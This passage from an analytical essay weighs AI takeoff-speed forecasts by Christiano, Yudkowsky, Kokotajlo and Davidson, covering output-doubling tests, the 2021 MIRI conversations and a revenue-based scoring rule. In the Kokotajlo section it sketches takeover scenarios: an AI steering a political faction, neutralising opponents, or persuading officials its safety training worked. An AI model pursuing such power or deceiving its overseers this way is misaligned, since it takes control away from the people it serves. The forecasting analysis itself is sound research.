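| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
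| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Year 5 is the first year in which output doubles. Over the four years before that, output rises from 101.2 to 200, which a little ordinary growth in human output would make a full doubling. So tripling every year is about the fastest growth in AI output that still counts as a slow takeoff. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces only half as much as humans, and output does not double in the four years before it.

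The model is a counterexample to the claim that a slow takeoff can't show up in output first, but it also supports much of the worry behind that claim. At the end of year 1, three years before the explosive year begins, AI produces less than 4% as much as humans do, and nobody could identify its effect in the growth figures. The tripling economy also fails the eight-year condition from 2018, since output rises by less than half in the eight years before its first two-year doubling begins. The economy would pass only if AI output grew more slowly, by a factor of slightly less than two each year.

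Christiano thought AI output was already growing more than threefold a year, but he expected several things to slow the takeoff. Humans and AI should produce more together than separately, and even modest complementarity of this kind spreads the growth over a longer period. Factories and computers also take time to build. Investment, which had driven much of AI's recent growth, can't keep multiplying once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. One commenter replied that complementarity was low enough to ignore, but said he would expect a slow takeoff if he changed his mind about this.

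Some considerations pointed the other way. Few humans work on AI research, so AI could speed up its own development once it did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. Overall, Christiano now put the probability of a fast takeoff, by his 2018 definition, at 40–50%, up from 30%. He put nearly all of that on outcomes close to the boundary between slow and fast. His probability for the much more abrupt jump his opponents had in mind had fallen below 10%.

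By 2023, Christiano thought he had almost an even chance of failing his own test while being right about the disagreement it was meant to settle. He also conceded that the result might depend on how one values AI research relative to other intellectual work. Some reasonable measures might show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, so a result near the boundary would settle very little.

### A point of no return before growth

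Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, objected to output as a measure in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He thought people worried about AI should care most about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the danger. Some set of AI abilities will eventually speed up the economy, and some set, possibly different, will bring about the point of no return, each after its own delay. Anyone who expects the two events to happen at about the same time has to show that both the abilities and the delays are similar, and Kokotajlo saw no good reason to think they are.

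He listed many ways in which the point of no return could come before economic growth sped up. Speeding up the whole economy means automating a great many jobs, which requires AI cheaper than human workers. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could still direct a political faction. Taking power might also be faster than bringing new products to market, which requires factories, testing and customers. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival governments might keep their best AI to themselves, so that nobody can buy it. An AI might not need to seize power if it could persuade the people in charge that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid.

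Kokotajlo's historical example is the European empires. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output seemed to be on the same trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. He warned against relying heavily on this analogy. An obvious weakness is that the conquests came generations before faster growth, whereas the question about AI is whether a few years of visible growth will come before a loss of control. Christiano was not persuaded. He expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each generation widely before a much better one replaced it.

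Kokotajlo proposed judging a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: whether there are smaller failures to learn from, how varied the AI systems are, how worried people are, how many groups are at the frontier, and how strange the world has become. He then described two futures in which this standard and the output standard give different results.

In one of them, companies make large profits from weaker AI for years and everyone is alarmed about what is coming. But new technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. By then, AI research is already in runaway acceleration, and growth goes from 3% to 300% "without stopping at 30%". Christiano had described his opponents' scenario in nearly the same words, yet this future has almost everything else he expected. In the other future, a government takes over the country's computing centres and builds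 a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI neutralises its opponents quickly, but it is too expensive to transform the economy. World output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow even though people lost control near the start.

The future with profitable weak AI is the harder case for a test of the discontinuity view, because output stays flat even though the AI industry matters a great deal. An observer who looked only at output would count this future as evidence for the wrong side.

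### Ability and effect

Davidson's report distinguishes a capabilities takeoff, which is how quickly AI's abilities improve around and beyond human level, from an impact takeoff, which is how quickly AI's effect on the world goes from significant to transformative. A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can happen without the other. If regulation and safety concerns keep advanced AI out of the economy and then weaken over decades, its impact could grow slowly even though its abilities improved suddenly. If regulation blocks nearly all economic use until a misaligned AGI disempowers humanity by force, the impact would be sudden even if the abilities developed gradually.

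Output measures only AI's economic effect, and Davidson calls it a lagging indicator because dangerous abilities may appear long before any economic sign of them. Output can also stop responding to improvements in AI. In Davidson's model, even unlimited intellectual work would raise output only about fourfold until technology improved or people built more machines and buildings. Price statistics have a similar limit. If AI makes half of a basket of goods ten times cheaper, the basket costs 55% of what it did, and making that half ten thousand times cheaper would lower the figure only to about 50%.

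A transformation can also be hard to see in historical output figures. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* includes a graph of British output on which the Industrial Revolution is just part of a smooth exponential curve. The post uses the graph to support the gradualist view that great changes build up steadily. The graph also shows that someone who watched only British output might not have noticed an industrial revolution happening.

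In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson measured takeoff mainly by the share of intellectual work that AI could readily automate, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. He estimated that takeoff would last about three years, starting when this share reaches 20%. At that point, AI would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year if companies used it wherever it was profitable. This share is closer to what the two sides disagree about, but Davidson admitted that it would be hard to measure in practice. His forecasts also ignore the delay between developing AI and deploying it, which could keep output flat.

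In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra suggests instead measuring how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year. This avoids some of the complications of measuring output. But on the fast-takeoff view she describes, physical technology doesn't improve much while AI is rapidly improving itself, so this measure could also stay flat until very late.

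### What flat output can show

A completed four-year doubling of world output would be strong evidence for the gradualist view, which predicts one, over the discontinuity view, under which it is unlikely. Ordinary growth is much weaker evidence for the discontinuity view, because Christiano's definition specifies the order of the doublings but not their dates. If takeoff is twenty years away, both views predict ordinary growth now, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

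Ordinary growth in world output becomes informative when a forecaster expects a gradual takeoff at an early date. Suppose the forecaster expects output to double during 2030, for the first time in a single year. By the four-year condition, it must also double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029, which takes average growth of 19% a year. If output grows by 3% in 2026, growth must average 25% over the next three years. If it grows by 3% again in 2027, growth must average 37% over the last two. Each year of ordinary growth makes it harder to believe in both a gradual takeoff and a doubling in 2030, though the forecaster can give up either one.

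People had used a version of this argument against early dates, telling Kokotajlo that if he saw a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032, he must also see nearly a 50% chance of 8% world growth by 2025. The inference holds only if AI affects output years before it becomes transformative, which is the gradualist view itself. Someone who expects a jump can accept the early date and reject the 2025 forecast, so flat output can't show that a jump is far away.

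World output also can't show that AI has mattered little so far. Davidson estimated that AI would have to add about $0.5 trillion a year to world output to have automated 1% of intellectual work, when estimates of the whole AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion. If AI's contribution grew from nothing to $0.5 trillion over five years, it would raise annual growth in a $100 trillion economy by about a tenth of a percentage point. A recession or a change in oil prices could easily hide an effect of that size. Christiano reached a similar conclusion about his own measure in his reply to the 2023 post, where he wrote that the biggest question was probably how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative.

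## 2021: what Yudkowsky ruled out, thought unlikely and allowed

On 14 September 2021, three and a half years after Christiano's essay appeared, Yudkowsky responded to it section by section in an online chat, at the request of the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. Christiano joined that evening, and the two argued. They talked again on 20 and 21 September, this time with Ajeya Cotra. MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, published the first of the transcripts on 22 November (MIRI 2021).

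The conversations took place more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The best-known language model at the time was GPT-3, and OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that writes computer code. The conversations therefore record what Yudkowsky, the leading advocate of the discontinuity view, expected before AI became a large business.

Yudkowsky never set out his forecasts in one place. He was tired and often sarcastic, and he said he didn't know much about the period before AI destroys or completely transforms the world. He still took a position on many possible events, some much more firmly than others.

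| How firmly he spoke | Course of events | His position in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out, or nearly so | World output doubles over four years before the end | Confident that it would not |
| Ruled out, or nearly so | AI research spending and AI revenue both reach the trillions | "Pretty darn prohibited" |
| Ruled out, or nearly so | AI passes a Turing test in which skilled judges try hard to tell it from a human | Not before the end |
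| Expected | World output grows by about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone | His main forecast |
| Expected | GPT models need a large change of design before they really understand things | Expected before the end |
| Unlikely but possible | AI raises world growth to 10% in a year | Would count for Christiano |
| Unlikely but possible | One AGI project costs more than $50 billion | Would count weakly for Christiano |
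| Unlikely but possible | One AGI project costs $10 trillion | Would favour Christiano by perhaps 20 to 1 |
| Unlikely but possible | AI is "a pretty big deal" in 2031, without AGI | Mildly surprising |
| Allowed | AI companions become a $100 billion industry | Possible by 2031 |
| Allowed | Coding tools stall for five years, or spread to large numbers of programmers within two | Neither would surprise him much |
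| Allowed | Self-driving cars win approval in many countries | Possible by 2031 |

### Ordinary growth until the end

Yudkowsky mainly forecast that world output would keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone died within seconds. He took 5% to be the current rate, while Christiano put it at 3–4%, so the forecast is best read as ordinary growth. Yudkowsky reasoned that world output is the sum of a huge number of products, each made in many stages. If AI transforms one stage, the others still limit production, and total output hardly changes. He thought output would leave its trend only when an AGI could bypass the human economy and start its own.

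This is nearly the opposite of Christiano's four-year doubling, and Yudkowsky thought there were many separate reasons why no such doubling would happen. But he imagined an exception in which someone used a language model to persuade voters and politicians in a few rich countries to open their borders and permit more housing. World output could then double over four years before AGI arrived. He called this science fiction and added, in capital letters, that everyone would still die, so he didn't think the danger depended on his forecast about output.

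Yudkowsky's remark about trillions was a reply to a scenario Christiano had described, in which Google spends hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chip production expands enormously and the industry invests trillions. Yudkowsky first asked whether investors would be hoping for future profits or whether profits would already be in the trillions. Christiano said it would be mostly hope, though revenue would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky then called this whole scenario "pretty darn prohibited". An investment boom alone would have impressed him less. He had just pointed out that the market values of Tesla and Bitcoin had soared without much effect on steel production or the supply of housing.

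A little over an hour later, he wrote that there could be a trillion dollars of what looked like AI research while the decisive system was a strange prototype off to one side. The next day he accepted that AGI might even come by a route that had already made people rich, though he still expected AI's behaviour to be discontinuous and fatal. These remarks are consistent with his forecast, because he could think such an outcome unlikely and also think it wouldn't make anyone safer. But they show that even in 2021 he would have treated a trillion-dollar AI industry as a surprise about the economy and not as a reason to give up the threshold.

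On 21 September Yudkowsky said that once spending on a single AGI project passed $50 billion, an outside observer could fairly start to suspect that Christiano was right. He thought spending of $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, so someone who had favoured Yudkowsky by 4 to 1 should then favour Christiano by 5 to 1. He gave no ratio for $50 billion, and in a later conversation he said he could imagine reading a headline about spending on that scale years before the end.

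### Shallow AI and the strange prototype

Yudkowsky expected little early impact partly because of the discontinuity view. Developers train models such as GPT-3 by gradient descent, which adjusts a network in many small steps to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky thought models trained this way memorised an enormous number of shallow patterns and lacked what he called the core of generality, so they could cover many subjects and still be less deeply general than a chimpanzee. He said GPT-3 had few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete", and compared it to a car that drives itself well in 99% of situations. Such a car is almost worthless as a driverless car, because someone still has to sit behind the wheel.

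In 2008 Yudkowsky mentioned only in passing that a half-finished general AI mostly doesn't work. By 2021 he was applying a similar idea to a commercial product, which makes it a real claim about AI's impact before takeoff. He still couldn't rule out a shallow system having a huge impact, though he said that nothing in particular would force that outcome. He also thought people might build many useful things in areas where AI can practise against itself or learn from very large datasets.

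Christiano thought GPT-3 was simply dumb, not that it lacked any such core, and he expected its successors to improve smoothly to human ability as developers made them larger and adjusted the details. This disagreement looked testable, because Yudkowsky expected the GPT models to need a large design change first. But when Christiano listed some possible changes, Yudkowsky classed several of them as large, and Christiano concluded that the field was already making more than one large change a year. Yudkowsky answered that large changes seldom bring large improvements. That is reasonable, but with large changes so frequent, his forecast that one would be needed could hardly fail.

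Yudkowsky also doubted that the decisive system would come from the part of the industry that was earning the money. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane while other people spent far more on other ways to travel, and the first nuclear pile was a tiny part of military research. While DeepMind was working on AlphaGo, companies were investing billions in better software, but Yudkowsky knew of no other medium-sized team that was trying to build a similar system with a large company's computers. In each case, investment was spread too thinly to ensure that somebody had already tried nearly the same thing. An AI project might likewise spend $1 billion on the crucial method before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

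Yudkowsky borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's term "secrets" for things that people could find out but few yet know. He argued that Christiano's forecast assumes there will be no important secrets about how to build AGI, so that many companies see the profitable path and invest in it as early as they can. Yudkowsky thought this described a few mature industries, such as chipmaking, much better than it described most inventions. He also expected research prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale. He thought the company that built the decisive AI might be able to use the same technology for a true self-driving car, but that the world would end before regulators approved it.

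Christiano answered that overlooked opportunities become rarer as more money goes into a field. He accepted that there had been a jump in Go, and his best guess was that DeepMind's later system, AlphaZero, was about ten years ahead of the old trend. But very few people had been working on Go programs before a large laboratory took an interest. AI that could take over the world would be worth vastly more than a Go program, and he expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time anyone built it. He also argued that if a prototype could come from nowhere and end the world, other prototypes should come from nowhere and earn $100 billion a year.

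Carl Shulman, another researcher in the later conversations, made this point in terms of probability. He agreed that AI progress could speed up wildly once AI helped to improve AI hardware and software. But he argued that a huge and unprecedented leap in method at exactly that moment would be a further coincidence, so forecasters should give the scenario a lower probability. This is the best objection to the prototype argument because it is compatible with a very fast takeoff and applies only to the extra leap.

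The historical examples are less decisive than either side suggested. The Wright Flyer came from outside the main transport industry, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. However, as Cotra pointed out, the first flight did nothing at first for the travel industry, because aeroplanes still needed a great deal of improvement. The atomic bomb fits Yudkowsky's argument better, and Christiano called nuclear weapons the outer limit of what seemed plausible for AI. But the country that built the bomb accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending, by Christiano's estimate, so it wasn't an obscure outsider.

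If the prototype argument is right, the main AI industry's income is a poor guide to how close the decisive system is. Growth in AI revenue then wouldn't count against the discontinuity view, but slow growth wouldn't support it either.

### Regulators and bureaucracies

Yudkowsky's other reason for expecting little early impact concerned the economy rather than the nature of intelligence. He thought modern economies block most of the improvements that technology makes possible. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He argued that the laws that stop people from building houses would also stop AIs, and that flawless machine translation would not remove the legal barriers to trade and immigration.

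Yudkowsky's example of an invention that escaped regulation was Bitcoin. The authorities had outlawed e-gold, an earlier digital currency, so an e-gold that was 10% better would have achieved nothing. Bitcoin grew to be worth about a trillion dollars because regulators couldn't easily stop it. He concluded that cleverness brings economic rewards only when there is enough of it to get around the bureaucracy, and that most AI before the threshold would not be clever enough.

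The Bitcoin example also explains why he allowed for some very profitable AI. Companions and coding tools were relatively unregulated, and he said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose something like them. So his theory of institutions predicted that AI would have little effect on total output, but not that AI companies would earn little. He also noted that competition could keep their earnings well below the value to their customers.

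Christiano and Cotra replied that houses and medicine were the wrong industries to look at. Christiano thought explosive growth would start in factories, solar panels, robots, chips, mining equipment, power lines and data centres. These industries sell mostly to other businesses, and regulators interfere with them less. Businesses that make computing hardware and its inputs were already worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Christiano accepted that some places might refuse to build, but thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky answered that almost all governments in the developed world make the same mistakes, citing their rejection of open borders.

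Christiano and Cotra had the stronger argument in this exchange, because open borders are unpopular with voters almost everywhere, while governments compete to attract chip factories. Yudkowsky also made a partial concession when Christiano asked about hardware. He said that if AI greatly improved the whole process of making chips, this would be a more important part of a sudden takeoff than he usually imagined. He described a world in which output rises by only 10%, but does so because the production of computing power has quadrupled from 2.5% of the economy. He said this would feel more like his own story, so even a visible boom in chips would not clearly count against his view.

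### How one reason can fail without the other

Yudkowsky himself gave the best evidence that his two reasons are separate. On 21 September he said it was very plausible that a neighbouring world, with open borders and without restrictive laws on housing and medical supply, would see its output double before AGI hit it hard, though perhaps not within four years. Nothing would obstruct useful AI in that world, but the threshold would remain. So on his account, a large economic boom from AI would be compatible with a sudden takeoff.

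Conversely, AI might improve as smoothly as Christiano expected while regulators keep it out of most work. Output would stay flat, and an observer might wrongly conclude that Yudkowsky was right about a threshold. Christiano granted that obstruction could even cause a sudden takeoff. He thought one was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. The cause would be the change of policy, since the AI itself would have improved gradually.

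An observer therefore has to look at how AI makes money to tell which of Yudkowsky's reasons has failed. If hospitals and builders adopt it quickly, he was wrong about institutions. If customers pay large sums for general models that do many kinds of work, that counts against his comparison with the 99% self-driving car, which belongs to the discontinuity view. It doesn't refute the threshold, because a shallow AI can be much more useful than he expected and a deeper one can still cause a jump, but it removes one of his reasons for believing the gap between the two is so large.

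### Christiano's forecasts and his complaint

Christiano made more specific forecasts. He expected Codex's value to be modest compared with what it had cost to develop. He thought its annual value might quickly reach a level below $10 million and then double every year. In comments under the published transcript, he guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its value would grow closer to twofold than tenfold each year. He thought AI revenue would probably reach trillions of dollars before the end, and that world output would very likely have grown by 10% in a single year by then.

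Christiano's forecast for coding tools was surprisingly low. If their annual revenue started at $10 million in 2022 and doubled every year, it would reach $160 million in 2026, about $5 billion in 2031, and a trillion dollars only in 2039. Revenue in the billions by 2026 would be much faster growth than he expected, though he said he was only guessing at the shape of the curve. Anyone who counts rapid growth in AI revenue as a success for his general view should also count it as a miss for this forecast.

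He thought that making and developing AI hardware and software would probably account for 10–20% of the economy by the time AI took over its own improvement. He also predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose the high markup on its processors as competitors caught up. This forecast was riskier than most in the conversation. He admitted that he had lost a similar bet over the previous year, when his shares in other chip companies rose 50% and Nvidia's rose 70%.

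Christiano's main complaint was that Yudkowsky wanted credit for predictions he hadn't made. Yudkowsky had written that people who accepted arguments like Christiano's had been surprised by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Christiano said he had not found AlphaGo or GPT-3 especially surprising. He argued that Yudkowsky should be able to name something in the next few years that they disagreed about if he thought events had refuted gradualism. If they agreed about everything before takeoff, Christiano said, neither had a better record.

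This complaint is right, because a forecaster who allows an outcome earns less credit for it than one who called it probable. Christiano summed up Yudkowsky's view of Codex as "who knows, could be anything", and said Yudkowsky should therefore be a little surprised each time the boring thing happened. Yudkowsky replied that people call events boring and predictable only afterwards. He didn't recall AI researchers announcing a year before AlphaGo that they were about to beat the best players.

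Christiano also said that low growth in AI would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky, because he himself expected AI to grow to "absurd levels quite fast", while Yudkowsky's view was consistent with AI staying small. If low growth is more probable on Yudkowsky's view than on Christiano's, then high growth is less probable on it, so seeing high growth should move an observer towards Christiano.

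### The search for a bet

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including the economic value of language models after two, five or ten years, the size of industries, wages, robotics and test scores. He and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet that Yudkowsky could win before the world ended, because Yudkowsky's most confident forecasts were about the last stage, when there might be nobody left to pay him. For example, if they bet on whether world output would grow by 10% in a year, Christiano could win at any time, but Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended before that happened.

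Revenue was the most obvious measure on which sudden jumps might have shown up early, but Yudkowsky's theory of institutions meant that it couldn't test his view either. Christiano said he had mainly learned on the first evening that Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a model that earned a lot of money, even if someone could do so with a model that ended the world. Regulation and general sluggishness would prevent the first but not the second. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that the world-ending model would be special because it was the first to cross some threshold.

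For most other quantities, both men would have made the same forecast by extrapolating the existing trend. Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upwards but couldn't say which. He admitted that in 2015 he could not have picked Go as one of them. Cotra suggested a bet on how many trends in a basket of AI tests would break upwards within two or three years. This would have suited Yudkowsky's position well, but he doubted that they could agree on what counted as a break or on the probabilities.

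Even good bets would have settled the disagreement slowly. In the later comments, Christiano imagined eight possible surprises, each with a 4% chance in his view and a 12% chance in Yudkowsky's. If none of them happened, the evidence would favour Christiano by a factor of (0.96/0.88)⁸, or about 2. If exactly one happened, it would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of 3 × (0.88/0.96)⁷, or about 1.6. An observer with a strong initial opinion would still hold it after either outcome.

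The most promising candidate was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers, which Yudkowsky suggested in a later conversation. His view allowed AI to do astonishing things while the economy carried on as before, so an early proof would seem to fit his view better than Christiano's. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove it before world growth reached a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end at about 65% if the end was relatively far off, and 40% if it was about five years away.

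The hypothesis was an open problem in 2021, but AI helped to prove it in November 2026, well before any such growth. Yudkowsky thought 7% growth from AI was unlikely to come first, so his figures are a rough estimate of his probability of this result. On that estimate, the evidence favours him by a factor of 1.2 to 2. He deserves credit for suggesting the test, but the result doesn't shift the odds much, and Christiano said soon after the suggestion that a proof would not greatly surprise him. The two did later give different probabilities for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also tests mathematical ability rather than earnings.

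If a theory makes few distinctive predictions about the years before a jump, what happens in those years can't support it much. Yudkowsky could fairly say that his view fitted the world of 2021, but not that it had shown Christiano's way of thinking to be wrong.

### How fair Christiano's 2018 account was

Christiano had described his opponents as expecting a world much like that of 2018 until shortly before someone gained a decisive advantage. This largely matched what Yudkowsky expected. In a comment after the transcript came out, Yudkowsky summed up his story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply". He also agreed that no four-year doubling would come first. Christiano was wrong about the 3,000% growth, but the error matters little for a test because neither version includes the period of fast but not explosive growth that gradualists predict.

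He was less fair about the reasons. His 2018 essay said that people who expect a fast takeoff think something makes weak AI radically less useful. Yudkowsky did believe this about GPT-3, but much of his pessimism about output came from expecting regulation to hold back even useful AI. He thought output might double before AGI in a world with better laws. A reader of the essay could easily conclude that the threshold alone implied little economic change before AGI, but Yudkowsky's answers show that he also needed his view of regulation to reach that conclusion.

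Yudkowsky accepted that AI companions alone might become a $100 billion industry, though one of that size would hardly show in the growth figures. The popular version of the discontinuity view, in which AI has no impact before the jump, is therefore unfair to him. He did predict, with some confidence, that AI would not earn trillions across the whole economy before the end.

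## Christiano's 2023 proposal to score the views by AI revenue

In 2023, in *paulfchristiano's Shortform* on LessWrong, Christiano proposed measuring AI revenue instead of world output. That year's AI revenue was still a guess at the time. He wrote that on both views AI has a large effect on world output only fairly close to explosive growth, so output provides evidence only after a long wait. AI revenue should differ between the views much earlier. He therefore asked how large AI's economic impact would be before AI became powerful enough to double world output every year.

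On the gradualist view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in the years before explosive growth. Automating the rest of the economy would then look like a natural extension of the trend. On the discontinuity view they will earn less, but Christiano didn't know how much less, so he chose a range from $10 million to $10 trillion a year. At the low end, ten people in a basement build the decisive system before AI has earned much. The high end is just short of the gradualist forecast. Within this range, he treated the jump as equally likely to come at each tenfold step in revenue.

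### From revenue to odds

There are six tenfold steps in AI revenue between $10 million and $10 trillion. In Christiano's version, the discontinuity view therefore gives a one-in-six chance that the jump comes during any given step, such as while revenue is between $10 million and $100 million. If revenue reaches $1 billion without a jump, two of the six equally likely ranges have been ruled out.

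More generally, let R be annual AI revenue in dollars. The logarithm log₁₀ R is 7 at $10 million, 13 at $10 trillion, and rises by 1 with each tenfold step. The share of the probability used up by the time revenue reaches R is

(log₁₀ R − 7) / 6.

The remaining share, (13 − log₁₀ R) / 6, is the probability that AI would reach R without a jump if the discontinuity view were true. Under the simplest form of the gradualist view, this probability is 1. The likelihood ratio in favour of the gradualist view is therefore 6 / (13 − log₁₀ R).

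| Annual AI revenue reached without a jump | Probability used up | Probability remaining | Shift in the odds towards the gradualist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3 |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 1/6 | 6 |

Christiano guessed that AI revenue would be around $1 billion in 2023, so he thought people should already have made the first of these shifts. He expected revenue to reach $10 billion within two or three more years, if not sooner. He also thought the technology of the time could earn $10–100 billion a year without further progress or changes in regulation.

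Each factor in the table is cumulative, so someone who already shifted the odds by a factor of 1.5 at $1 billion should shift them by only a further factor of 2 at $100 billion. Later steps shift the odds more because fewer chances remain. The step from $1 billion to $10 billion shifts them by a factor of 1.33, the step to $100 billion by 1.5, and the step to $1 trillion by 2.

The effect of a factor of 3 on someone's opinion depends on their starting probability. A person who is 90% confident in a sudden jump has odds of 9 to 1. When AI revenue reaches $100 billion, those odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75%. For a person who is 99% confident, the odds fall from 99 to 1 to 33 to 1, which is still about 97%. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three. The same evidence would lower it to one in seven.

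These figures assume that the gradualist view is the only alternative. One commenter restated the test as a shift from Yudkowsky towards Christiano by a factor of about 1.5, and added that it was also a shift towards people who think AGI is impossible. Christiano more or less agreed with the restatement. Revenue of $100 billion equally supports the gradualist view and the sceptical view that AI will become a large and ordinary industry, like air travel. Revenue distinguishes between the two views only when it approaches the trillions that the gradualist view requires.

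### How much depends on the range

Christiano's most important choice was to spread the probability over orders of magnitude. If he had made every dollar between $10 million and $10 trillion equally likely, reaching $100 billion would eliminate only 1% of the probability, and reaching $1 trillion only 10%. The odds would shift by factors of 1.01 and 1.11, so the test would barely separate the views until revenue approached $10 trillion.

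His choice makes sense if AI revenue multiplies by about the same factor every year and the jump is equally likely to come in any year, because the jump is then equally likely to come at any order of magnitude of revenue. If the probability were spread evenly over dollars, the jump would almost certainly not come until AI earned trillions, which few people who expect a jump believe.

The ends of the range matter less. In a later comment, Christiano was willing to raise the upper end to $100 trillion, which adds a seventh tenfold step and makes the factor at $100 billion 7/3, or about 2.3. He said that by his usual definition the disagreement isn't technically settled until AI is earning about $100 trillion, though he thought a sudden takeoff would already be considerably less feasible at $10 trillion.

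Another participant in the thread thought the lower end was the problem. He noted that the translation industry was said to be worth $60 billion a year, and that tourists had used a free web translator in the 1990s even though it was bad. Anyone who had predicted that AI short of AGI would never earn $1 billion a year would have been very unreasonable. So in his opinion, reaching $1 billion confirmed something everybody already expected, and Christiano was using it to support a much more controversial claim about trillions. If the range starts at $1 billion, only four steps remain:

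| Revenue reached without a jump | Range $10 million to $10 trillion | Range $10 million to $100 trillion | Range $1 billion to $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1 |
| $10 billion | 2 | 1.75 | 1.3 |
| $100 billion | 3 | 2.3 | 2 |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 3.5 | 4 |

Christiano answered that $1 billion in revenue from general systems had not been obvious to him. He saw no reason to be sure beforehand that a model trained to imitate human behaviour could handle customer support, write marketing copy or help software engineers. His critic admitted guessing what people used to find obvious without checking what they had said. But the older texts mostly support the critic. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that, before its takeoff, found a kind of work with unlimited demand, and in 2021 he thought AI companions might become a $100 billion industry.

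Another reason to start at $1 billion is that Christiano believed revenue had already reached about that level when he proposed the scoring rule. The first factor of 1.5 therefore scores the discontinuity view on a forecast he wrote for it after the event. The later steps are a fairer test because he set the rule before anyone knew whether AI revenue would reach them. Under his original range, the steps from $1 billion to $100 billion together count for a factor of 2.

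The gradualist view may also deserve less than full credit. A gradualist can be certain that AI revenue will pass $100 billion, because it must do so on the way to tens of trillions. But the gradualist might have doubted that large neural networks would be the kind of AI that got there, or that they would get there before running into some obstacle. If the gradualist view gave only an 80% chance of reaching $100 billion without a jump, the factor falls from 3 to 2.4. If the upper end is also set at $100 trillion, the factor is just under 1.9.

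None of these changes reverses the direction of the evidence, and most leave the factor at $100 billion around 2 or 3. Only a quite different view of when the jump is likely to come would change the answer much.

### Who chose the distribution

Christiano chose the discontinuity view's probabilities himself, and the participant who brought up translation objected that they were not his prediction. The participant also said that his belief in a fast takeoff had no implications for the revenue of systems like these, which raises larger questions about what the theory covers. His first objection is fair regardless, because if an opponent writes a vague forecast for someone and then marks it down for being vague, the result depends partly on the opponent.

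Christiano said he was trying to find out what was true, and that if a view's supporters wouldn't say what it predicted, he had to judge it by his own understanding of it. He accepted that their probabilities might look nothing like his. For example, the discontinuity view might lose no credibility until AI revenue passes $1 trillion, then lose all of it between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. But he asked what principle would make an impact of $1 trillion possible and one of $10 trillion impossible.

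Another commenter described a belief that could reasonably lead someone to concentrate their probability for AI revenue in a narrow range. The belief is that there are two kinds of thinking, and that the weaker kind can do only a limited amount of useful work. A person who holds it would forecast revenue based on where that limit lies. The commenter added that the belief is about what AI can do, and that turning it into dollars takes further assumptions. The person would still need to give a range, because they have some expectation about how far the weaker kind will go.

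Yudkowsky's remarks from 2021 are a better guide to his expectations than an even spread. He allowed for a $100 billion industry in AI companions, but came close to ruling out a world in which AI revenue and research spending both reached the trillions. Suppose, for illustration, that he gave AI revenue a 70% chance of passing $100 billion before a jump and a 5% chance of passing several trillion. Passing $100 billion would then shift the odds against him by a factor of 1.4, and passing several trillion would shift them by a factor of 20. On these numbers, Christiano's rule penalizes Yudkowsky too much at $100 billion and far too little in the trillions.

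Someone who expects a discontinuity can also tie the jump to time instead of revenue. Christiano thought the most realistic way to expect a fast takeoff without predicting anything about existing systems was to expect AGI very soon, so that weaker AI has no time to become important. Suppose someone thinks the jump will come at a random moment in the next twenty years, whatever AI is earning. Fast revenue growth doesn't itself count against this view; only the years that pass without a jump do. If revenue goes from $1 billion to $100 billion in three years without a jump, the odds shift against the view by a factor of 1.18. If the same growth takes fifteen years, they shift by a factor of 4.

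One commenter thought Yudkowsky had meant this all along. In the commenter's account, Yudkowsky expected AI revenue to climb until AGI arrived, which might be when AI was already a ten-trillion-dollar industry but would probably be earlier. The economy would stay much the same only because there wasn't enough time to change it. Christiano thought, more simply, that Yudkowsky expected weak AI to have little effect, while he himself expected a large one. The 2021 conversations fit Christiano's reading better. Yudkowsky's reasons then for expecting little effect were the shallowness of models like GPT-3 and obstruction by regulators, not a shortage of time.

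### Revenue, cost and the systems that count

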